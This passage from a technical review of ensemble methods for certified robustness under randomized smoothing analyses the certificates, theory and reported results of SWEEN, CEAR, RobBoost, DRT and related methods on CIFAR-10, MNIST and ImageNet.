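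Multiple testing would be a problem if each smoothed member had its own confidence bound. With six members and a failure probability of 0.001 for each bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 0.006. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which would reduce the failure probability for each bound to 0.001/6.

Liu and colleagues state that they certified all their results with the algorithms of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. When CERTIFY is applied to the ensemble as a whole, it counts votes once and computes one bound, so no correction is needed. The reported computation is consistent with this use of CERTIFY, since a six-member ensemble needed 600,600 network evaluations per image, six times the 100,100 noisy copies that CERTIFY draws. The gains in ACR reported below also suggest it, because averaging the members' vote shares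 is very unlikely to have produced them.

The objection applies to Liu and colleagues' definition of their smoothed ensemble and to their theorems about it, which concern averages over the data, but not to their experiments. Each certificate in the experiments gives the same kind of guarantee as one from Horváth and colleagues, and is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001. It applies to the classifier that returns the class the ensemble votes for most often. As the example with the dissenting member shows, this is not always the class with the highest expected probability.

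### How CEAR defines and certifies its ensemble

A recent method leaves a similar ambiguity. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, train each member at a different noise level, drawn at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value. The members also learn from a teacher network's softened probabilities instead of the plain labels. Each member i then receives a weight λ_i proportional to its certified accuracy on a validation set. The ensemble F and its smoothed version G are

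F(x) = the class c with the largest λ₁P(f₁(x) = c) + … + λ_M P(f_M(x) = c)

G(x) = the class c with the largest P(F(x + ε) = c)

Sadig and colleagues' text describes G as a set of separately smoothed networks, but their formulas and algorithm smooth the ensemble as a whole. The algorithm adds noise to the input, gives the same noisy copy to every member, combines the outputs and records one class. The rest follows CERTIFY, with a single lower confidence bound for the whole ensemble, so the certificates are valid in principle.

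The experiments are harder to check because Sadig and colleagues do not report n or α for them, and some of the figures look wrong. At σ = 0.5, they report that their weighted ensemble certifies 5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0, which is 4σ. With α = 0.001, that would take at least 218,000 samples. Every other method in the comparison scores zero at that radius. The same ensemble also scores zero there on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, although it certifies 43% of those images at a radius of 1.75. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the certified accuracy of a single network rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. This is impossible because any input certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one.

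Small differences between the combination rules in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that one rule is better, and the ranking also varies with the radius and the experiment. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with members trained at varied noise levels, weighted averaging had a certified accuracy of 68% at radius zero, compared with 63% for majority voting, but at radius 1.0 it had 23%, compared with 24% for majority voting. On TinyImageNet at σ = 0.125, with members trained at a common noise level, majority voting was ahead at every radius that any method could certify.

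Sadig and colleagues also test what they call a geometric median. They define it as the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists, so a single extreme member has little influence. But when they analyze how much computation it needs, they describe averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. That gives a geometric mean, which always picks the same class as the standard method of averaging the logits. If their code follows this description, the rule they present as new is equivalent to the standard one.

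There is no comparison with an equal-weight average of probabilities, though weights proportional to certified accuracy are often nearly equal. For example, five members with certified accuracies of 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% would have weights from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

### What SWEEN's theory guarantees

SWEEN learns its weights by solving an optimization problem, and Liu and colleagues prove two results about how good the weights can be. Both use a general measure of robustness, the γ-robustness index:

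I_γ(g) = the average of γ(certified radius of g) over the data distribution

The function γ sets the value of a certificate of a given size. If γ(r) = r, the index is the average certified radius (ACR). If γ(r) is 1 for radii of at least R and 0 otherwise, the index is the certified accuracy at R. A third choice of γ measures the volume of the certified region.

The first result is a lemma that treats each trained network as a random draw from the networks that the training procedure could produce. With high probability, a large enough sample of networks has some weighting whose index is almost as high as that of the best mixture of all the networks that the procedure could produce. The lemma requires γ to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. ACR meets this condition, but certified accuracy at a chosen radius does not, because its γ jumps from 0 to 1.

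The number of members needed is enormous. In the proof, the requirement is

K > 256 · L⁴ · C² · M · (1 + √(2 ln(1/η)))² / τ⁴

Here τ is the permitted shortfall in the index, η is the probability of failure and M is the number of classes. L limits how fast the index can change with the probabilities, and C, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the best mixture weights the possible networks. With ten classes, η = 0.05, τ = 0.1 and both L and C equal to 1, K must exceed 300 million. Halving τ multiplies this by 16. Setting L to 1 is optimistic, because the radius rises very steeply as p_A approaches 1. Fewer members may well be enough in practice, but the lemma cannot show that six or eight are.

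The lemma also concerns expected probabilities, for which the order of smoothing and averaging makes no difference. With two classes, the convexity argument above then implies that no mixture has a higher ACR than the best single network (ignoring Liu and colleagues' cap on the radius, which is far above any realistic value). With more classes, a mixture can gain by spreading the remaining probability over several rival classes. If one member gives A and B 0.50 each and another gives A and C 0.50 each, their average gives A 0.50 and each rival 0.25. The radius is then positive under the formula that includes the runner-up's probability, but not under the simple formula in CERTIFY. The theory therefore does not explain the gains that Liu and colleagues measured by counting votes.

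The second result is a theorem about finding the weights. Fitting means choosing nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and minimize the average loss of the weighted, smoothed probabilities on a set of labelled images. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, this is a convex problem with one variable per member. It has no suboptimal local minima, so standard methods find the best weights. According to the theorem, the fitted weights come close to the lowest expected loss of any mixture if there are enough members, images and noisy copies. The number of images must grow with the square of the number of members.

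This guarantee covers the loss, not the certified radius. It also requires the loss to be bounded and Lipschitz, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

Estimating every member's smoothed output on every image would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues instead freeze the trained members and choose the weights that minimize the ensemble's cross-entropy on noisy images. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 2,000 training images to do this. For ImageNet, they use a thousandth of the training set, and the members have already trained on those images. A member that has memorized its training images could therefore get more weight than one that does better on new images.

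### SWEEN's results without an equal-weight baseline

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with Gaussian augmentation, SWEEN outperformed its best member by a wide margin.

| Members | ACR of the best member | ACR of SWEEN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ResNet-26 and ResNet-32 | 0.556 | 0.630 | 13% |
| Six ResNets with 20 to 110 layers | 0.574 | 0.680 | 18% |
| Eight ResNet-110 with different seeds | 0.581 | 0.691 | 19% |

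Ensembling raised certified accuracy more at large radii. The ensemble of six architectures reached 71.7% at radius zero, against 69.6% for its best member, and 31.0% against 24.7% at a radius of 1.0. For the eight identical networks, the figures were 71.3% against 69.7% at radius zero and 32.6% against 24.9% at 1.0. Gains were smaller with MACER, a stronger training method. An ensemble of six MACER-trained networks reached an average certified radius of 0.751, 7% above that of its best member.

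Mixing architectures brought no clear advantage over using one architecture with different seeds. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 reached an ACR of 0.781, while three ResNet-50 networks reached 0.816. The best single network in each ensemble scored about the same, 0.726 and 0.727 respectively. However, the other two networks were larger in the second ensemble, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing architectures.

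None of these figures shows what the learned weights contribute. Liu and colleagues report the average and best scores of the individual members, but no score for an ensemble with equal weights in the main text or appendix. The rows they label as averages are easy to mistake for the performance of an averaged ensemble, but they give the mean performance of single networks.

As the nearest substitute, Horváth and colleagues combined ten ResNet110 networks with equal weights at the same noise level, also with Gaussian augmentation, and ACR rose 21%, from 0.535 to 0.648. Equal weights therefore brought at least as large a relative gain as learned ones, though the comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues trained their networks for 400 passes through the data and Horváth and colleagues for 150. In Horváth and colleagues' direct comparison of the four rules, learned weights did slightly worse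 than equal ones with both training methods.

### When unequal weights help

The variance model explains why weights make so little difference among similar members. If every member's margin has variance v under noise and every pair has correlation ζ, the variance of a weighted average is

v · (ζ + (1 − ζ) · (w₁² + … + w_k²))

The sum of squared weights is smallest, at 1/k, when all the weights are equal. Unequal weights give the same variance as a smaller ensemble with equal weights. For example, if five of ten members have a weight of 0.15 and the other five have 0.05, the squares add up to 0.125, so the variance is the same as for eight equally weighted members. Learning the weights therefore can't improve an ensemble whose members are equally good, but it does little harm when they are strongly correlated. With ζ = 0.82, the variance in this example rises by only about half a percent.

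Members of unequal quality are a different matter. Consider two members in the two-class Gaussian case, the first with a certified radius of r₁ on its own and the second with a smaller radius r₂, and let ρ be the correlation coefficient between their margins under noise. With the best possible weights, adding the second member increases the radius only if

r₂ > ρ · r₁

With equal weights, and margins that vary equally under noise, the condition is stricter:

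r₂ > (√(2(1 + ρ)) − 1) · r₁

For ρ = 0.8, adding the second member helps if its radius is at least 80% of the first member's with the best weights, or about 90% with equal weights. Between these limits, the second member hurts the ensemble with equal weights but helps it with well-chosen ones. Below 80%, its best weight is zero.

In an earlier study, *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) include the equal-weight baseline that is missing from the work on SWEEN. They developed a weighting method called RobBoost. They compute a deterministic lower bound on each member's margin when every pixel may change by up to a fixed amount, rather than using randomized smoothing. They rescale the members so that their margins are comparable, then choose weights that increase the lower bound of the combined margin. They measure verified error, the share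 of test images for which they cannot prove that the ensemble stays correct.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. The CIFAR-10 networks had similar verified errors, between 54.7% and 55.1%, and combining them with either equal or learned weights gave 53.61%. The MNIST networks varied more, with verified errors from 43.0% to 51.6%. Equal weights gave 43.9%, worse than the best single network, while learned weights gave 42.8%. Zhang and colleagues note that the best weights in this experiment were close to one fifth each.

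Weighting the networks helped more when their architectures varied. For twelve MNIST networks and the largest perturbation tested, learned weights lowered the verified error from 38.6% to 36.6%. For eleven CIFAR-10 networks, they lowered it from 51.7% to 49.5% for a small perturbation, but only from 74.5% to 74.3% for one four times as large. Part of the benefit came from leaving some networks out, which shrank the MNIST ensemble from 9.1 to 5.7 megabytes.

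These results support using weights when members differ in quality, but they only partly apply to randomized smoothing. RobBoost chooses its weights to improve the certified margin, whereas SWEEN minimizes cross-entropy on noisy images, which does not directly reward a large certified radius.

Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles with unequal members under randomized smoothing. They combined networks from three training methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and weighted them equally.

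| | Consistency | SmoothAdv | MACER | Consistency and SmoothAdv | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.546 | 0.542 | 0.518 | 0.572 | 0.567 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 75.2% | 74.4% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| At radius 0.25 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 69.0% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| At radius 0.50 | 57.0% | 56.2% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| At radius 0.75 | 46.6% | 48.0% | 39.0% | 50.6% | 48.0% |

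Adding the MACER network to the other two lowered ACR from 0.572 to 0.567. Horváth and colleagues explain that weaker members reduce the performance of stronger ones. But the MACER network is weaker only at large radii, and it is the best of the three at small radii. With it, the ensemble certified 14 more of the 500 test images at radius zero and 13 fewer at radius 0.75. No single weight for this network is best at every radius. ACR depends heavily on large radii, so it obscures the improvement at small ones. Someone who needs certificates at one radius would do better to choose the weights by certified accuracy at that radius.

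Horváth and colleagues also conclude that mixed ensembles improve much less than ensembles of similar networks. The mixed pair gained 5% over its better member, while ten Consistency networks gained 7% over one, but this compares two networks with ten. With the smaller ResNet20 architecture, three Consistency networks gained only 3%, so the mixed pair did well for its size.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, an equal-weight ensemble combined three SmoothAdv networks that Salman and colleagues had trained against attacks of different strengths. The networks' individual ACRs were 1.011, 1.002 and 0.927, and the ensemble's was 1.065. At radius zero, however, the ensemble classified 38.6% of the images correctly, compared with 40.6% for the best single network. The weakest network was 32.0% accurate at radius zero but was the best of the three at a radius of 3.5.

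## Training the members to differ

Networks trained separately from different random seeds already differ somewhat. Horváth and colleagues find that this is enough for ensembles of 3 to 50 members to have noticeably lower variance under noise. But the correlation between members, ζ, limits how much averaging can reduce the variance, and it was about 0.82 for the input they examined. One way to lower ζ is to train the members together and penalize similar responses to the same noise.

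### Which differences matter

Ensemble members can differ in at least three ways:

- Diversity of errors means that they misclassify different images.
- Diversity of non-maximal predictions means that they agree on the correct class but divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong ones.
- Gradient diversity means that different changes to the input lower their margins fastest. A member's gradient lists how quickly its margin changes with each pixel value, and two members are diverse in this sense if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is low.

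Two networks that classify every test image correctly have no errors to differ on, but their gradients can still be at right angles. In that case, a small change to an image that lowers one network's margin as fast as possible leaves the other's almost unchanged.

Two earlier defenses trained ensemble members to differ, aiming to stop an attack on one member from working on the others, but neither offered certificates. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trained the members to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, because forcing accurate networks to make different errors would reduce accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) penalized high cosine similarity between the gradients of the members' training losses. *On the Certified Robustness for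 Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) then applied gradient diversity to randomized smoothing.

### The max-margin ensemble

Yang and colleagues analyze two ways of combining members. The first takes a weighted average of their probabilities, usually with equal weights. The second, the max-margin ensemble, uses only the prediction of the member with the largest margin, which is the probability of its top class minus that of its runner-up.

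Suppose an ensemble has two classes and three members, whose margins in favor of the correct class are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.3. The average is slightly negative, so averaging gives the wrong answer, while the max-margin rule gives the right one. Reversing all three signs makes averaging right and the max-margin rule wrong. With two members and two classes, the rules always agree, because the sum of two margins has the same sign as the one with the larger absolute value.

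The max-margin rule chooses a member afresh for each noisy copy. Smoothing each member separately instead, and then following the one with the most consistent votes, gives a weak guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that, if all the members are correct, the certified radius is only the average of the largest and smallest member radii, so two members with radii of 1.2 and 0.4 would give 0.8. An attacker can weaken the better member's majority while pushing the other member towards a confident wrong answer.

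In theory, the max-margin rule outperforms plain averaging when there are enough members and their scores are independent and uniformly distributed. Real members' margins are strongly correlated and closer to Gaussian than uniform, and plain averaging is steadier for independent Gaussian scores. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues, which used three members, the two rules never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

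### Short gradients and large margins

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues gives conditions under which an averaged ensemble is robust at a radius r. Let m̄ be the ensemble's margin for the correct class over one rival on the image x, and let ḡ be the gradient of that margin. These are the averages of the members' margins and gradients. A Taylor expansion describes the margin on a nearby image:

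margin at x + δ = m̄ + ḡ·δ + remainder

The first two terms are a linear approximation of the margin, and the remainder accounts for its curvature. The theorem requires every member to be β-smooth, meaning that the gradient of each class probability changes by at most β times the distance the input moves. Because a margin is the difference between two probabilities, its gradient can change twice as fast, so the remainder is at most β‖δ‖² in absolute value.

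An attacker who can move the input by at most r lowers the flat slope most by moving directly against the gradient. This reduces the margin by r‖ḡ‖, give or take the remainder. The lowest margin within the radius therefore lies between

m̄ − r‖ḡ‖ − βr² and m̄ − r‖ḡ‖ + βr²

The ensemble is robust if the lowest margin is positive for every rival class. Dividing by r gives two conditions:

- If ‖ḡ‖ ≤ m̄/r − βr for every rival, the ensemble is robust (sufficient condition).
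- If the ensemble is robust, then ‖ḡ‖ ≤ m̄/r + βr for every rival (necessary condition).

Both conditions are easier to meet when the average gradient is short and the average margin is large. The average gradient is short if the members' gradients are short or if they point in different directions and partly cancel.

Yang and colleagues call diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary" for robustness, but the sufficient condition and the necessary condition have different thresholds for gradient length, 2βr apart. With m̄ = 0.6, r = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a gradient no longer than 1.0 guarantees robustness and one longer than 1.4 rules it out. Between these values, the ensemble may or may not be robust. The thresholds coincide only if β = 0, when every margin is linear. Diversity itself is not necessary, since identical members with short enough gradients also meet the sufficient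 condition.

### How Gaussian noise limits the curvature

Ordinary neural networks can curve very sharply, which makes β so large that the theorem says almost nothing. Averaging a member's probabilities over Gaussian noise limits the curvature. If f is the probability of a class and t is the component of the noise ε along some direction, the second derivative of the averaged probability in that direction is

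(1/σ²) · E[f(x + ε) · (t²/σ² − 1)]

Since f lies between 0 and 1 and t²/σ² has a mean of 1, β is at most (1 + 1)/σ² = 2/σ².

This bound makes the theorem usable, but only at small radii. The sufficient condition requires m̄/r to be larger than 2r/σ², and the margin m̄ is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. The condition therefore cannot guarantee any radius above 0.71σ, even for an ensemble with the largest possible margin and no gradient. A sharper calculation lowers the bound on β to about 0.48/σ², which raises the limit to 1.44σ. The gradient of a margin averaged over noise is at most about 0.8/σ long, so with β = 2/σ² the necessary condition is uninformative at radii above 0.4σ, where every ensemble with a positive margin meets it.

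Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions become coarse at large radii but report that training based on them still works there. Their best-known result is at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5, which is 3σ and far outside the range where the theorem can guarantee robustness. The theorem also concerns average probabilities, whereas the experiments compute certificates by counting votes, which Yang and colleagues treat as an approximation. The theorem motivates the training method but does not explain the size of the gains.

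### The same result from the variance model

For linear margins, the theorem and the variance model of Horváth and colleagues agree exactly. With two classes and a margin of m + g·ε, the variance model gives a certified radius of m/‖g‖, which is also the largest radius the theorem allows when β = 0.

Now take two members with equal margins m and gradients g₁ and g₂ of equal length ‖g‖, at an angle θ. The covariance between their margins is σ² g₁·g₂ = σ²‖g‖² cos θ, and each margin has a variance of σ²‖g‖². The correlation ζ is the ratio of the two, so ζ = cos θ. The average gradient has the length ‖g‖√((1 + cos θ)/2), and the ensemble's radius is therefore

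(m/‖g‖) · √(2/(1 + ζ))

The variance formula gives the same factor for k = 2. A corollary by Yang and colleagues, comparing an ensemble of two with its members, also reduces to this expression when there is no curvature. A cosine of 0.82 increases the radius by 5%, a cosine of 0.5 by 15%, and a cosine of 0 by 41%. The model of Horváth and colleagues excludes negative values of ζ, but training could in principle produce them, and a cosine of −0.5 would double the radius.

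Curvature weakens the corollary considerably. If curvature is large enough to reduce the guaranteed radius by about 10%, the corollary implies a gain only for cosines below about 0.64. Members as similar as those of Horváth and colleagues would not meet this condition, even though averaging them helps in practice.

### Diversity Regularized Training

Yang and colleagues turn the two conditions into a training method, Diversity Regularized Training (DRT). Let m_i be the probability that member i gives the correct class minus the probability it gives its own runner-up. For each pair of members i and j, DRT adds two penalties to the training loss:

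Gradient diversity loss = ‖∇m_i(x + ε) + ∇m_j(x + ε)‖

Confidence margin loss = −(m_i(x + ε) + m_j(x + ε))

The gradient diversity loss is small if the gradients are short or point in opposite directions. The confidence margin loss falls as the margins grow. Two weights, ρ₁ and ρ₂, set the strength of the penalties:

total loss = Σ standard losses + ρ₁ · Σ gradient diversity losses + ρ₂ · Σ confidence margin losses

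The procedure has three steps:

1. Train three networks separately, with Gaussian augmentation or SmoothAdv.
2. Continue training them together at a low learning rate, using the total loss. The penalties apply only to pairs in which both members classify the noisy copy correctly.
3. Combine the members by averaging or by the max-margin rule, and certify the whole ensemble with CERTIFY.

On CIFAR-10, each of the two training stages takes 150 passes through the data. One training step of DRT with Gaussian augmentation takes 3.82 seconds, compared with 6.39 seconds for SmoothAdv. The second stage doubles the number of passes, although Yang and colleagues call the method lightweight.

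With three members, the gradient diversity loss always rewards lower sensitivity to the input as well as diversity. Two members can bring the loss to zero with large gradients that point in opposite directions, but three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another, so the loss for three members reaches zero only if all their gradients are zero.

Adding up the penalties for pairs also sometimes favors the wrong arrangement. Three gradients of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart cancel, which is ideal for the ensemble, but their total penalty is 3. If two of them instead point the same way and the third points the opposite way, the total penalty is only 2, although the three do not cancel. Yang and colleagues considered penalizing the sum of all the gradients, which would follow the theorem more closely. They decided against it because all the members would need to have the same runner-up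 class, which is less likely for a whole ensemble than for a pair.

### Results on three data sets

Yang and colleagues compared DRT with single networks trained by Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv, MACER and Stability (a method that penalizes changes in the output under noise). They also compared it with SWEEN and with plain ensembles of three networks. They ran certification on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet, with the usual sample count and failure probability. The table shows certified accuracy for SmoothAdv networks, with equal weights in the ensembles.

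| Data set | Radius | One network | Plain ensemble of three | DRT ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 80.2% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 24.0% | 24.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 37.2% | 38.6% | 38.8% |
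| ImageNet | 2.5 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 29.0% |

DRT helps most at large radii. On ImageNet, it improves results at a radius of 2.5 but loses more than five percentage points at radius zero. A single MACER network does much better than the DRT ensemble at small radii on ImageNet, certifying 57.0% of the images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 46.6% for the ensemble.

Yang and colleagues report their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results in a way that makes DRT appear to avoid this trade-off. At each radius they give the best figure from any noise level and any setting of ρ₁ and ρ₂, so the figures at different radii can come from different classifiers. The MNIST ensemble that certifies about 35% of the images at a radius of 2.5 is only 82.0% accurate at radius zero, where the reported figure is 99.1%. Choosing the best setting on the test images also favors the method with the most settings.

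The appendix gives results for individual settings and also shows the downside on CIFAR-10. The next table is for SmoothAdv networks at σ = 0.5, again with equal weights.

| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 60.6% | 47.9% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| Plain ensemble | 61.1% | 48.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |
| DRT, ρ₁ = 0.2, ρ₂ = 5 | 62.2% | 50.3% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
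| DRT, ρ₁ = 0.5, ρ₂ = 5 | 61.9% | 50.2% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| DRT, ρ₁ = 1.0, ρ₂ = 5 | 56.4% | 48.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% |
| DRT, ρ₁ = 1.5, ρ₂ = 5 | 56.1% | 47.2% | 39.8% | 29.4% |

With a weak gradient penalty, DRT improves slightly on the plain ensemble at all four radii. The large gain at a radius of 1.5 appears only with a strong penalty, which lowers accuracy at radius zero by about five points. DRT therefore offers a choice between accuracy and large certificates, much as SmoothAdv does for a single network.

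### How much of the gain comes from diversity

DRT can increase the certified radius by shortening each member's gradient, enlarging each member's margin, or making the members' gradients point in different directions. Only the last is diversity, and only the last requires an ensemble. Yang and colleagues did not report the angles between the trained members' gradients, but they certified a single member of a DRT ensemble on its own. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best setting at each radius.

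| Training | Radius | Ordinary network | Three ordinary networks | One DRT member | Three DRT members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 47.4% | 53.6% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Gaussian | 1.5 | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.0 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 39.5% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 28.6% | 30.3% |

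At a radius of 1.5, an ordinary network has a certified accuracy of 21.9%, while an ensemble trained using DRT with SmoothAdv reaches 30.3%. A single member of that ensemble reaches 28.6%, so about 80% of the gain does not depend on averaging.

DRT seems to work mostly by making each network more robust by itself, rather than by making the members more diverse. If diversity were the main effect, averaging should help DRT members more than ordinary networks, but it helps them less or equally in every row of the table. The gap is largest for Gaussian augmentation at a radius of 1.0, where averaging adds 6.1 points for ordinary networks and 0.6 for DRT members. Yang and colleagues write that the strength of the single members surprised them. In every row, one DRT member matches or beats the average of three ordinary networks with a third of the network evaluations.

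Yang and colleagues also applied the two older diversity methods to ensembles trained with Gaussian augmentation. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 15.4% with Kariyappa and Qureshi's method and 16.8% with that of Pang and colleagues, compared with 15.9% for plain averaging and 24.9% for DRT. Yang and colleagues attribute the older methods' weaker results to their lack of theoretical guarantees. A more specific explanation for Kariyappa and Qureshi's result is that their method penalizes only the angle between gradients, not their length.

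Yang and colleagues also tested each DRT loss separately, again with Gaussian augmentation. At the same radius, certified accuracy was 17.2% with the confidence margin loss alone and 20.2% with the gradient diversity loss alone. The gradient diversity loss contributes more, especially on MNIST, where at a radius of 2.5 it alone matches the 29.0% achieved with both losses, while the margin loss alone reaches 13.7%. But these tests cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of shorter gradients, because the gradient diversity loss promotes both.

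Starting from pretrained SmoothAdv networks instead of Gaussian ones also raises the DRT ensemble's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24.9% to 30.3% at a radius of 1.5. Some of the remaining gain could come from the extra training in the second stage rather than from the two penalties. Yang and colleagues do not report the test that would measure this, which is to continue training with both penalties switched off.

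### Is plain averaging only marginally useful?

Yang and colleagues call the gain from a plain ensemble marginal and usually less than 2%. Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raise ACR by 5% to 21% over their best member. Part of the disagreement comes from the units, since an increase from 21.9% to 24.2% is a gain of 2.3 percentage points but a relative gain of about 10%.

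Absolute gains at the same radius are easier to compare. The table covers plain ensembles on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The ensembles of three are from Yang and colleagues, and the ensemble of 50 is from Horváth and colleagues. The ensemble of eight is SWEEN, which uses learned weights but no diversity training.

| Radius | Members | Training | One network | Ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
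| 1.0 | 3 ResNet-110 | Gaussian | 23.1% | 29.2% | 6.1 |
| 1.0 | 8 ResNet-110 | Gaussian | 24.9% | 32.6% | 7.7 |
| 1.75 | 3 ResNet-110 | Gaussian | 5.4% | 7.5% | 2.1 |
| 1.75 | 3 ResNet-110 | SmoothAdv | 17.1% | 19.0% | 1.9 |
| 1.75 | 50 ResNet-20 | Consistency | 16.8% | 20.0% | 3.2 |

The groups' measurements are broadly compatible at equal radii. The gains in points are small at a radius of 1.75, where few images can be certified, and considerable at 1.0. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues, equal-weight averaging gains more than 2 points in 10 of 18 comparisons. The word "marginal" fits their MNIST results better, and it also reflects the choice of a large radius and SmoothAdv networks for the headline example.

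Their ACR figures for Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 show gains of 4% to 6%, near the lower end of the range that Horváth and colleagues report. The largest gains in that range come from ensembles of ten, so ensemble size explains part of the difference. One of the ACR figures for SmoothAdv is hard to believe. At σ = 1.0, ACR is 0.730 for one network and only 0.689 for the ensemble, even though the ensemble has higher certified accuracy at all nine radii from 0 to 2.0.

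### Mixing training methods

Training members with different methods can also make them differ, without joint training. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind SWEEN, test this approach, which they call EsbRS. They also introduce AdvMacer, a training method that finds adversarial versions of the training images, as SmoothAdv does, and then rewards a large certified radius around them, as MACER does for the original images.

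Their theory extends the variance model to unequal members. Let a be the largest variance of any member's margin and b the largest covariance between any two members. With equal weights, the variance of the ensemble's margin is at most

b + (a − b)/k

Mixing training methods can help by lowering the covariance b. The covariance of two quantities cannot exceed the larger of their variances, so b can never be larger than the variance a, which is the case where Liu, Hoang and colleagues say ensembling may do harm. Averaging can still do harm if one member is much better than the rest.

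They tested ensembles of three on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows ACR.

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SmoothAdv | 0.541 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| One MACER | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 |
| One AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 |
| Three AdvMacer | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| One AdvMacer, two SmoothAdv | 0.572 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| Two AdvMacer, one MACER | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.801 |
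| One AdvMacer, two MACER | 0.570 | 0.723 | 0.760 |

Combining AdvMacer with SmoothAdv beats three AdvMacer networks by 1.4% and 0.6% at the two higher noise levels, but loses by 1.9% at σ = 0.25. This shows that similar members are not always best, contrary to what Horváth and colleagues concluded from their mixed ensembles. However, the gains are small for a test on 500 images, and the table doesn't include an ensemble of three SmoothAdv networks, which might have done as well as the mixture.

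Mixing in MACER networks was less successful by this measure. At σ = 0.5, both mixtures have a lower ACR than a single AdvMacer network, and at σ = 1.0, the ensemble with two MACER networks has a lower ACR than a single network of either kind. However, accuracy at radius zero rises at σ = 0.5, from 58.4% for one AdvMacer network to 65.0% with two MACER networks added.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues also calculate separate weights for each input. They estimate the variances and the covariance of two members from a few noisy copies of the input, adding small random changes to the networks' parameters to imitate different training seeds. They then choose the weights that minimize the estimated variance. For two AdvMacer networks at σ = 0.25, this gave an ACR of 0.576, compared with 0.572 for equal weights, 0.567 for the max-margin rule and 0.554 for one network.

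These weights also create a problem for the certificate, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires the same base classifier at the original and the attacked input. If the weights depend on the original image, the certificate covers an ensemble that keeps those weights, but the method would calculate new ones for an attacked image. Recalculating the weights for every noisy copy would solve this, but would take about 100 times as many network evaluations. The reported certification time rose only from 18.0 to 26.3 seconds per image, so the method evidently calculates the weights once per image. The max-margin rule does not have this problem because it is fixed and applies separately to each noisy copy.

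More recent work also varies how the members train. CEAR (2026) trains each member with a different noise level, but its reported figures are inconsistent, so it is hard to judge whether this helps. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) still describes ensembles for randomized smoothing as networks with the same architecture and different random seeds, and criticizes them mainly for the computation needed to train so many networks.

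## Several predictions from one shared network

Ensemble members can share part of their computation, so adding a member takes less compute than adding a separate network. But this sharing tends to raise ζ, the correlation between the members' margins under noise, so averaging removes less variance.

Several small classifiers, called heads, can all use the features that one network extracts from a noisy copy of an image. If the noise wipes out a useful feature, every head loses it. Separately trained networks also lose features to noise, but not always the same ones. The heads also share the network's training history, so an image that the network handles badly is hard for all of them.

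Sharing can still be worthwhile if ζ rises only slightly. With ζ = 0.82, the value Horváth and colleagues estimated for one input, five separate networks reduce the variance to 86% of a single network's, and two reduce it to 91%. Five heads do at least as well as two separate networks if their ζ is at most about 0.89.

### A network with five heads

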